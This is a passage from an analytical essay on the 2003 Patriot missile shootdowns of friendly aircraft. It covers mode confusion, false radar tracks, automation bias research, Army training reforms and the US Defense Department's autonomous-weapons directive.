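Crews had good reason to want one, because their radars often showed missiles that did not exist. Before the invasion, Riggs was in a battalion's operations center in Kuwait when soldiers saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report later acknowledged that a battery in Jordan had met false missile tracks before the war and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.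 At least some crews, then, did not trust the system blindly, because they knew that it produced false missiles and were struggling to tell them from real ones.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s, one flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Patriot battalion that Riggs had traveled with was covering the American advance through the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the road to Baghdad. Before the war, the battalion's intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads.

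The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a summary released by US Central Command. According to that summary, one battery identified a track as an incoming Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected it too and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery's own position. Riggs's sources say that this battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery itself, and that the track looked unlike any of the false ones the crew had seen.

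The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command center, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to be prepared to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system engaged as soon as a launcher was ready. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that two interceptors hit White's aircraft and killed him. They were PAC-3s, a newer type that destroys its target by flying into it.

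Riggs's sources also say that an operator could press a tab to display more data on a track, including whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone had read the data. The screens then showed that the target was gone, and the crews celebrated.

### Why the safeguard failed

Two settings determined whether a battery would fire: the engagement mode and the state of the launchers.

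| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Holds fire until a person authorizes the shot |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires at any track that meets the preset conditions |

While its launchers are on standby, a Patriot battery cannot fire in either semi-automatic or automatic mode. Making a launcher ready releases the shot in automatic mode, whereas in semi-automatic mode the crew can still refuse it.

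The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it as the missile seemed to approach. This is a clear case of mode confusion, because he understood his order but was wrong about the state of the system that would receive it. He was in the command center, and the mode was a setting on batteries that other people were operating, so he had to know or remember it.

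The safeguard could easily have failed even if he had remembered. An officer who sees a missile approaching will naturally ready the launchers first and use the remaining seconds to study the track. In automatic mode, readying the launchers also made them fire, so the officer had to take his second look before that step, when he believed he had the least time.

The Navy's Fire Inhibit Switch can also block the weapons while the firing rules stay active, but the officer at the Aegis training center turned its key only when he wanted the ship to fire. The word "ready", however, suggests that there is another step before firing. If the tactical director had ordered the crew to switch to semi-automatic before readying the launchers, he would have gotten what he wanted, but the crew would have had only seconds to approve the shot if the missile was real.

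Standby may have prevented other mistaken shots, and some crews did question what the system showed them. According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for White's wingman change from unknown to ballistic missile. That battery had orders to launch, but it was farther from the front and had more time, and its officers examined the flight data first. They did not fire, and the wingman survived. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and had lost contact with the command center. It was allowed to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

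### Whether a person decided to fire

Published accounts conflict on whether people were in the loop. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) hold that people were in the loop and had the final decision in both shootdowns, but trusted the wrong signals from their radars. According to *Controlling armed robots* in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley attributed the shootdowns to a system "used in automatic mode". The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic". Breaking Defense (2017) reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down.

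Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown refers to an automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles, which suggests that a crew could let the computer engage these missiles and still have to approve shots at other targets. Part of the confusion comes from applying "automatic" to the whole battery.

The RAF board's findings are the best evidence on the Tornado, and they suggest that a person decided to fire. The board found that the crew launched the missile, had about a minute to decide and could have delayed, which does not fit a system firing by itself. The computer had also labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so an automatic setting for ballistic missiles would not have covered it. Some doubt remains because the Ministry of Defence summary does not say which mode the system was in. Breaking Defense was reporting on Hawley's 2017 paper, which discusses automatic mode at length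 but does not say that it was in use for this shot.

It is less clear whether a person approved the F/A-18 engagement. According to The Washington Post, Central Command's summary stated that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean that a person did. Hawley and Riggs's sources instead describe an order about the launchers that led to an automatic launch. Hawley had read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people who knew the cases, and Riggs published his similar account 13 years earlier. "Gave an order that caused a launch" could easily have become "ordered a launch" in a short public summary. The more detailed version, in which nobody decided to fire, is more likely to be right.

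Horowitz and colleagues cite Hawley for their claim, but his account of the F/A-18 does not support it. A person was in the loop only in the sense that the battery could not fire until someone readied a launcher. After the order to ready it, people were on the loop, with a few seconds to notice that missiles had launched and to destroy them in flight. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, probably approved the wrong shot. Their training and the software need attention. The F/A-18 case would call for a change in how commanders combined the settings even if every operator had been excellent.

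### Postol's ghost targets

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's success in 1991, first suspected that the way Patriot handled IFF replies had caused the shootdowns, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* in April 2003. He later argued in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that the cause was Patriot radars interfering with one another.

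A radar measures distance by the time its echo takes to return. When two similar radars work in the same mode and illuminate the same aircraft, the first may receive its own echo and then, slightly later, a pulse from the second that has also bounced off the aircraft. If the first radar processes the late pulse as its own echo, it registers a false object farther away in the same direction. In one of Postol's examples, the delay is 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 km in that time, and the radar halves that distance to account for the round trip, so the false object appears about 15 km beyond the aircraft. If the aircraft is 30 km away at an altitude of 9,000 meters, the false object appears 45 km away at 13,500 meters.

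Postol calculated that at some aircraft altitudes and radar spacings, the ghost would move and descend much like a short-range ballistic missile. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries this close together.

Electromagnetic interference explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. Hawley also attributes the F/A-18 track to interference and believes there was no missile. He thinks the interceptor opened its own seeker, found no missile and hit the nearby aircraft. Postol thinks an interceptor that could change targets this way had a faulty homing system. The RAF board traced the Tornado's misclassification to the aircraft's own flight path, so a false track isn't needed to explain that case. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working,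 so nobody can check the F/A-18 case properly. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

Whether a second look could have saved White depends partly on the cause of the error. If the computer had mislabeled a real jet as a missile, more data would have shown it moving at a jet's speed. If the track was a ghost of the kind Postol describes, the data might have shown a missile's speed and descent, and a careful operator could still have taken it for a missile. The battery that spared White's wingman had waited to examine the data, which suggests that at least some of the false tracks looked wrong on inspection.

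Both explanations also weaken the evidence that persuaded the command center. According to Central Command's summary, reports from two batteries made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile. If only one false track in ten appeared on a second battery's screen, a second report would make a false alarm ten times less likely. But the second report may add almost no evidence if the same aircraft confuses the same software in both batteries, or if their radars interfere with each other.

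### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well against Iraqi ballistic missiles. US units engaged nine, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while the batteries were operating, more than 4,000 for every missile the batteries engaged.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The two errors came in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000, a rate an engineer might call reliable. They would have been a smaller share of engagements if the enemy had fired more missiles.

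| Real missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 9 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

If there had been only one real missile and Patriot had made the same two errors, two of its three engagements would have been wrong. With nine real missiles, keeping wrong engagements below 1% of the total would have required an error rate of about one per 450,000 sorties, roughly 22 times lower than the actual rate. The Defense Science Board noted that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere.

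Two shootdowns are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 6,000 sorties to one per 170,000. Many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the rate among flights that did would be higher.

The count of shootdowns also leaves out false tracks that did not lead to a shot. Riggs reports hundreds of them. If there were 200, alongside nine real missiles, about 96% of the missile tracks on Patriot screens were false. This figure is rough, because several batteries may have seen the same false track and some appeared before the war began. Even so, crews could not safely assume that a missile symbol meant a missile. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles, because the only track that US Patriot units engaged as one was the Tornado.

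Crews who learned to trust the system were thinking about how rarely it made a mistake, but they also needed to know how likely a missile symbol was to be correct on a night with hundreds of friendly aircraft and few incoming missiles. A protocol designed for a heavy missile attack is based on the assumption that most missile symbols are real. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

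Firing could still have been the right choice despite the base rate. In the example with one real missile, a crew that shoots at all three tracks stops one missile and kills three airmen, going by the actual losses in 2003. If that missile would have killed more than three people, shooting at all three tracks loses fewer lives than holding fire, and a chemical warhead aimed at a crowded base could have killed far more. The numbers most strongly support any easy check that helps tell the aircraft from the missile, such as reading a track's speed or waiting to see whether its path changes.

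### What the investigators concluded

Central Command decided in May 2004 that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command found no negligence and attributed the mistaken identification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF, and that no one faced discipline. The RAF board accepted that the crew had followed the rules but criticized, among other things, the rules themselves, the classification criteria, the training and the routes that returning aircraft had to fly. The route procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

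The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes shared data much less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". It wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, which became the aim of the Army's later reforms.

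The Army's board of inquiry criticized training more harshly than the RAF board did. In an extract that Hawley quotes, it called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The RAF board had considered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained. The two findings are compatible because the soldiers had met the Army's standard, and the Army board thought that standard was too low.

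Central Command released its summary of the F/A-18 inquiry in December 2004. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, but the summary gave no details. The Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. The board believed he had enough evidence at the time to stop it.

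Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. Both crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. The tactical director would also have had to realize within seconds that the order he meant as preparation had led to a launch, and then doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed. The board's strongest point is that other officers in the same campaign doubted a missile symbol and held fire. But the officers who held fire on White's wingman were farther back and had more time, and those who held fire the next day already had reason to distrust the system.

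Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the Army apparently did not follow the recommendation. White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He blamed the Army for not warning the Navy and the Air Force that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. In his last email home, Nathan White wrote about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", but his father said the only warning the pilots received was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

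## 2003 to today: attempts to give Patriot crews real control

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Army units with large air defense missiles, barred Patriot batteries from engaging any track, even in self-defense, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley gives no date for the order. According to Riggs's sources, the battery that shot down White could still fire on its own the next day, so the order probably came later.

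The new rule made sense against aircraft, because a jet like the Tornado might take a minute or more to reach the battery and an Air Force controller could see flights that the battery could not. It was a problem against ballistic missiles, which the batteries were there to stop. In the earlier example of a falling Scud, the crew has under nine seconds to decide. If it spends 15 seconds reporting the track and getting an answer, the missile is 26 km away when the interceptor leaves, and the two meet about 10 km from the battery instead of the planned 15, which leaves no time for a second shot. If the exchange takes 30 seconds, the missile lands before the battery can fire.

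Hawley says the timelines for ballistic missiles are often too short for such a request to be practical, and that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. But Patriot did not fire again in that war, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for it to engage. After the order, no Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft and no missile got through because of the order, which would also have been true if the batteries had been switched off.

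The Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot in January 2017, when Hawley published his account. A commander could keep that authority and still respond to a ballistic missile in time by giving permission in advance, for example to shoot at any missile falling toward a particular base. The commander would then be approving a description of a target, as an Aegis captain does with a doctrine statement.

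### What the Army's researchers recommended

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory. Vane wanted an explanation of how air defense units had reached the point where incidents like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of the shootdowns. Over the summer and fall, Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the cases and watched crews train.

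The team briefed him in October 2004 and made two recommendations, which Hawley set out in his 2007 review. The first was that the Army rethink what the machine did, what the operators did and who commanded whom, so that people could supervise the system effectively. The second was that it build crews with much more expertise. By effective supervision Hawley meant that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision to fire. A soldier who accepts the machine's recommendation without examining it does not meet that standard, even if the soldier presses the button.

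A month later the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It wanted Patriot to move toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training to include confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises".

The two sets of advice differ over ballistic missiles, which in Hawley's view leave no time for a person in the loop. Meeting his standard against that threat requires earlier control over which tracks the system may engage and under what conditions, and Patriot's automatic mode offered very little such control.

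### The test of 2006

The Army put many of its software fixes into a release called Post-Deployment Build 6. In 2006 a test unit tried out both the new software and a new command arrangement, called the Fire Coordination Center, in the same test.

The Fire Coordination Center was a cell in the battalion's command post, loosely modeled on an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. If it worked, it would take over the decision to fire from the operators in the battery's van and the small battalion post above them. The reasoning was that two people in a van could no longer run such engagements, and that more people with a better view of the airspace would be less likely to mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

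If the decision moved to a higher level, the people in the new center would have to prove that they made better decisions and made them quickly enough. Hawley names the speed of the decision cycle as a significant issue. People at a higher level can also lose track of the engagement mode. The order that led to White's death came from a battalion command center, where the tactical director did not have the batteries' engagement mode in mind. A larger staff would have helped him only if one of them had been watching that setting.

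Hawley's team followed the test unit's training from the fall of 2005 and grew alarmed. Instructors completed the scheduled events, but the crews did not reach the required level of performance, and the training spent too little time on air battles. In the test's simulated battles, the crews again engaged friendly aircraft far too often. They also encountered the conditions that produce such mistakes, including lost network connections, tracks that dropped off the system and tracks the system had matched wrongly.

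These results are weaker evidence about the software than they look. If a poorly trained crew shoots at a friendly aircraft in a test, the fault may lie with the software, the crew or both, and the test cannot separate them. Hawley takes the term "hollow test" from congressional auditors for a test that meets a testing requirement but reveals nothing about the system. The testers made the problem worse by rewriting parts of the script to work around what the crews could not do. But the failure does show that the Army could not bring one selected unit up to standard in most of a year, even though it knew that outsiders would be watching. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

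The Army's rules then made it easy to leave the problem uncorrected. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the program manager has to submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan as a condition for releasing the equipment to units. The evaluator may report a training fault to the training command, but it judged that it had no authority to demand a plan. Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support a conditional release, on the promise that fixes would follow. According to Hawley, the release request mostly ignored the human performance problems.

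### What had changed by 2017

Hawley credits the Army with real improvements and thinks the most important may be accepting that the system can be wrong. Instructors now teach crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, and they use incidents like those of 2003 as training cases. A crew taught this way would at least know to check a track's speed before accepting a missile symbol. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, nobody checked the speed in time.

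| What the researchers and the Defense Science Board wanted | What the Army did | What Hawley still found lacking in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| More human control over engagements | Changed the chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions | An automatic mode with few points where a person can influence it |
| Training that includes confusing cases and surprises | Added false-track incidents and instruction in questioning the system | Courses not substantially longer, and mostly additions to older ones |
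| Crews with real expertise | Began revising training to stress judgment over drills | Operators who leave the job before they become proficient |

The Army adopted the changes that fit its existing courses and command posts. It was slower to adopt those that would have cost money, taken soldiers away from other work or changed how it moves people between jobs. In 2007 Hawley traced much of the difficulty to budgets, regulations and the habits of air defense units. He admitted that specialists like him could warn decision makers about these obstacles but could not change them.

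Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when units tested software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and operators met something they had not trained for. This pattern would make sense if crews had learned to recognize particular false tracks instead of learning how the system goes wrong. An instructor can teach a class that a descending jet may look like an anti-radiation missile, but the next error will probably look different. Hawley gives no counts, so it is unclear from his account whether such incidents became rarer between 2006 and 2017.

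Training crews to doubt the system can also go too far. If instructors make half of the missile symbols in an exercise false, crews get plenty of practice at catching them. But in a real bombardment nearly all the symbols will be correct, and crews trained this way may hold their fire too long. Hawley argues that crews must learn from experience when the system deserves trust and when it needs scrutiny. That takes years in the job, which the Army's assignment practices did not give them.

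He concluded that Patriot in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise such a system. He thought Patriot crews still did not qualify as high-reliability organizations, a term that the organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use for groups that avoid serious failures in dangerous and unpredictable work.

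### A network in place of a lone battery

The Army's longer-term answer to the isolation of Patriot batteries in 2003 is the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects radars and launchers of different types through one command network. In 2007 Hawley listed an integrated battle command system among the changes that might give soldiers better control. A crew on such a network can judge a track using data from several radars in different places and is not limited to its own battery's sensor and launchers.

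The crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link to its headquarters, so a network of this kind would have helped them. It might also have exposed the false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. If that track was a ghost of the kind Postol described, a different type of radar on another frequency would probably have shown a jet and no missile.

But the network has to decide which radar reports belong to the same object, and any mistake it makes reaches every post. In 2003, the command center became more confident because two batteries reported the same missile. A single track built from several radars would look even more convincing, and an operator would find it harder to tell which radar had introduced an error. The 2006 test had already produced wrongly matched tracks and lost connections. Crews that normally rely on the network also need to practice working without it, which adds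 to their training load when the Army was already falling short on training.

In 2017, Hawley also criticized the successor systems then in development. The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and doesn't seriously evaluate how people use a system until development is nearly complete. By then a program has little time or money to redesign anything, so operators have to handle any flaw in how people and software share the work. Hawley's assessment is now more than nine years old, and both the crews and the software may have improved since. He proposed testing whether experienced operators using early versions catch the system's mistakes in real time, and that is still the right test for IBCS.

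### Approving a shot and vetoing one

The Defense Science Board's advice rests on the assumption that an operator who must approve each shot will catch more errors than one who can only veto shots. Whether that is true depends on what operators do with tracks they don't have time to examine.

In an invented case, a system labels 100 tracks as missiles. The crew has time to examine 60 and judges all of those correctly. The real missiles are spread evenly between the examined and unexamined tracks.

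| Arrangement | Quiet week: 10 real, 90 false | Heavy attack: 90 real, 10 false |
|---|---|---|
| The crew must approve, and holds fire on tracks it has not examined | 4 missiles not engaged, no false tracks engaged | 36 missiles not engaged, no false tracks engaged |
| The system fires unless the crew vetoes | All missiles engaged, 36 false tracks engaged | All missiles engaged, 4 false tracks engaged |
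| The crew must approve, and approves tracks it has not examined | All missiles engaged, 36 false tracks engaged | All missiles engaged, 4 false tracks engaged |

Requiring approval protects friendly aircraft only in the first row. In the third row, where crews approve by habit, the result is the same as with a veto. No single arrangement suits both weeks, because a crew that holds fire when in doubt does well when attacks are rare and badly in a bombardment.

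Experiments on pilots give some idea of which row is realistic. A modern airliner's computers fly most of the route, and the pilots instruct them and approve changes. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) studied this arrangement with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control (clearances). Every descent contained a different conflict between what the pilots needed and what the controller or the automation proposed, which the pilots had the power to refuse.

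They often missed the conflict and so let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the clearance was sound but the automation carried it out incorrectly, and they were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, explain which conflicts they mean. A controller might clear an aircraft to "descend" to an altitude above its current one, which is impossible. Other conflicts arise during execution, when the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the right thing in an unwanted way. In one real example of doing more, a flight computer deletes all the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot changes the landing runway. Its designers assumed that the pilot would want to replan the descent, but a pilot who is only moving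 to a parallel runway still needs those limits.

Pilots tend to miss such an action because they check whether the automation has done what they asked. They look for the new runway, find it and move on. An air defense operator can make the same mistake by checking that the system has selected the right track and a ready launcher, because neither check shows whether the track is a missile.

The amount of work the machine does before it asks for approval also seems to matter. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a 2001 paper by Olson, then an Air Force major, describes a 1999 simulator study that is probably the same experiment or part of it. In some runs, a system automatically loaded the controllers' clearances into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a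 higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot.

This result weighs against Hawley's earlier view that the machine could take over the keyboard entries a Patriot operator made in semi-automatic mode. He may have been right that these entries gave the operator little control. But the pilots who entered clearances by hand had at least read the altitude, and automating an operator's tedious steps may remove the last chance to notice a strange number. Typing, however, takes seconds that a crew facing a ballistic missile does not have.

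Olson's (1999) doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly detected fewer conflicts, but that low trust in the automation also went with poor detection. Olson's explanation was that pilots could not predict what the automation would do, so they had nothing to compare its behavior with, and that the displays did too little to reveal that behavior. If this holds for air defense, teaching crews that Patriot makes mistakes will not by itself make them good at finding those mistakes. The Army's newer lessons in how to query a track are therefore more useful than a general warning would be.

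The experiment is a limited guide to air defense. The pilots were judging flight instructions in a simulator, not deciding whether to kill anyone. Every descent contained a conflict, whereas conflicts are much rarer in ordinary flying, and pilots who rarely see an error may look less hard for it. Olson and Sarter also did not include runs in which the automation would act unless the pilot vetoed it, so they showed that approval is a weak safeguard under time pressure but could not show whether a veto is weaker.

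### Who should choose the missile

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain studied how controllers would manage Tomahawk cruise missiles that they could redirect in flight. The Navy was still designing this version of the missile and expected a single strike to involve as many as 128 of them. If an enemy air defense launcher switched on its radar, the controller would have to choose which missile to divert.

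Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, split the choice of a missile for a target into steps and asked how much of each to automate. Finding the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead is a long search by fixed rules, so they gave it to the computer. Choosing among those missiles may depend on things the computer does not know, such as an intelligence warning that another target is about to appear.

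They were equally wary of letting the computer choose a missile and then ask for approval, and of letting it choose one and give the controller a short time to object. In both cases the controller would skip the earlier steps and see only the result. They thought automation bias could then lead the controller to accept the computer's choice even when it was wrong. By this argument, the choice between approval and veto matters less than whether the controller has worked through the evidence before the computer presents an answer.

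Cummings and Guerlain's experiment tested the narrower question of whether a recommendation helps at all. They recruited 70 engineering students, dropped six who failed a quiz on the symbols, and gave the rest about an hour and a half of training with six practice sessions. Each student then made two retargeting decisions from a printed sheet. One version of the sheet showed a table of missile data, and the other added icons that marked suggested solutions. The researchers measured how long the students took and whether they chose correctly.

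They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and created a potential for automation bias, and they kept automation to a minimum for this decision in the Navy design. But the participants were students who each made two decisions using a paper sheet, which is very different from the work of a trained controller in a war. A professional who had seen the computer fail a few times might use its suggestions more carefully, or might have become used to accepting them. Nobody in the experiment had to approve or stop an action, so it tested only the effect of advice, and the comparison between approval and veto still rests on theory.

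Olson summarizes other research on pilots that helps explain why time pressure does so much damage. People in a hurry use less information, examine it less thoroughly, give more weight to the source they consider most important, and settle on one approach. For a Patriot operator, that source is likely to be the label on the screen. Even finding the right information may not be enough. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page that would have exposed an error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

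A 1995 accident shows how long recovery can take. The crew of a Boeing 757 nearing Cali, Colombia, accepted a new approach at short notice and entered the letter "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a beacon near Bogotá instead and turned the aircraft almost all the way around. The pilots needed nearly a minute to realize they were flying the wrong way, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for the whole engagement.

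### Whether anyone can supervise such a system reliably

Hawley came to doubt that better training could make people fully reliable at supervisory control. He calls the present situation a "dangerous middle ground", in which machines are not reliable enough to work alone and people are not good at stepping in. He argues that accidents like those of 2003 will remain possible, and calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system will sooner or later produce.

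In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 paper, took a more hopeful lesson from the Navy. He thinks trained Aegis crews show that people can keep control of a weapon that can fire by itself. The crew he watched at Dahlgren let the system fire only when they meant it to, and stopped one automatic engagement in flight.

The evidence for Hawley's view is more extensive and comes from harsher conditions. It includes a war, the 2006 test and later tests in which operators faced unexpected situations. The pilots in Olson's study, professionals in a familiar aircraft, also missed problems. However, nearly all of the Patriot evidence comes from crews that Hawley considers undertrained. It shows that poorly prepared people supervise badly, but not how well-prepared people would perform.

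Scharre's evidence has the opposite weakness. He watched skilled sailors in a simulator who knew that a target was coming, so he saw their procedures at their best and learned little about their vigilance. Captain Galluch's account of months in the Gulf with no doctrine active also suggests that Aegis crews seldom have to do what Hawley thinks people cannot, which is stay vigilant while supervising an automated system for long periods. They leave the weapons locked for most of a deployment and unlock them briefly when they expect an attack, so the crew is already alert when supervision begins. A Patriot battery that guards a city against ballistic missiles may have to be ready to fire at any minute for months, and a ship that expected missiles without warning would face much the same demand.

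Some research supports Scharre's view. In studies of instrument approaches flown on autopilot, pilots could detect failures better when automation reduced their workload and left them the same information about what the aircraft was doing. This suggests that bad supervision is partly a design problem. An Aegis captain who can set the system to fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles but keep manual control for aircraft has fewer doubtful tracks to watch than a Patriot officer with one switch for a whole class of targets.

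Hawley also accepts that some organizations manage work of this kind, such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. He notes that several such groups had to build their own subcultures, often at odds with the larger organizations around them. For the Army, that would mean keeping Patriot operators in the same job for years and letting them fail difficult exercises without counting the failures against the unit.

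Scharre and Hawley would both want experienced crews who know how the system fails and decide when it may fire by itself. They disagree more about how much this would achieve. If Scharre is right, such crews could be trusted with automatic mode. If Hawley is right, they would make fewer mistakes but would still sometimes shoot down a friendly aircraft, so commanders would have to keep automatic mode for attacks heavy enough to justify the risk. The Army could find out which of them is closer to the truth by training some batteries to that standard and then testing them with false tracks they did not expect. According to Hawley, crews in 2017 still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient.

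## 2012 to 2026: rules that exempt urgent defense, and the shootdowns since

In November 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that choose their own targets. The directive added two rounds of high-level review before the military could field such a weapon. But it exempted most defenses that could already fire by themselves, provided they protect people against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers.

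Two people who worked on the text have since explained it in public. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version. His visit to the Aegis training center also produced much of the public account of Aegis's firing modes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text in 2023. Both are well placed to know what the drafters meant, though they are explaining their own work.

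### What the directive requires

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous system is "operator-supervised" if an operator can watch and stop it. Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special are both operator-supervised, with a person on the loop.

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum decision time and doesn't list what a person must check, so the appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another. An operator might exercise judgment by approving a single shot, and a captain by approving a doctrine statement weeks earlier. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, pointed out that the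 revision kept the phrase about human judgment unchanged. American diplomats had made that phrase the center of their position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it reaches the troops, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research and engineering.

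The exemption for air and missile defense applies only if an operator supervises the system, the system fires only at "materiel targets" (equipment, as opposed to people), and it is used for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In 2012 the system also had to be in the same place as the people it was protecting. The 2023 revision dropped that condition and added a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

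| Weapon and use | Senior review under the 2012 text | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that steers itself to a target a person chose | No | No |
| A crewed ship's defenses, firing by themselves at a salvo while an operator supervises | No | No |
| A supervised launcher that defends a distant base over a network | Yes | No |
| The same supervised defenses on an uncrewed vessel | Yes | No |
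| A drone that finds and attacks enemy tanks by itself | Yes | Yes |

Scharre explains that the old condition kept people close enough to a weapon to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A remote supervisor has only the display and the network. In 2003 the officer whose order led to Lieutenant White's death was in a command center, away from the launchers, and was mistaken about their mode. The directive addresses this problem in general terms by requiring displays to give clear feedback on the state of the system and to indicate which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Patriot's console evidently did not meet that standard, which a warning such as "making these launchers ready will fire them" would have met.

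The limit to materiel targets protects people less than it seems to, because aircraft usually have people in them and Scharre lists aircraft among the objects a supervised system may engage. The limit rules out an automatic gun that shoots at soldiers, but not automatic fire at a track that turns out to be a friendly jet.

The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Pentagon staff must record, before development and again before fielding, that the intended use qualifies. In the spring of 2003, Patriot would probably have qualified because it was intended to stop ballistic missiles, which are time-critical, even though many friendly aircraft were also flying. Under the directive, regional commanders need specific approval to use a system outside the exempt purposes, but the directive doesn't specify when a threat is heavy enough for a battery commander to use automatic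 mode. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) similarly finds that the policy as a whole is detailed on how to develop autonomous weapons but offers little guidance on when, where and how to use them.

### No rule requires a person in the loop

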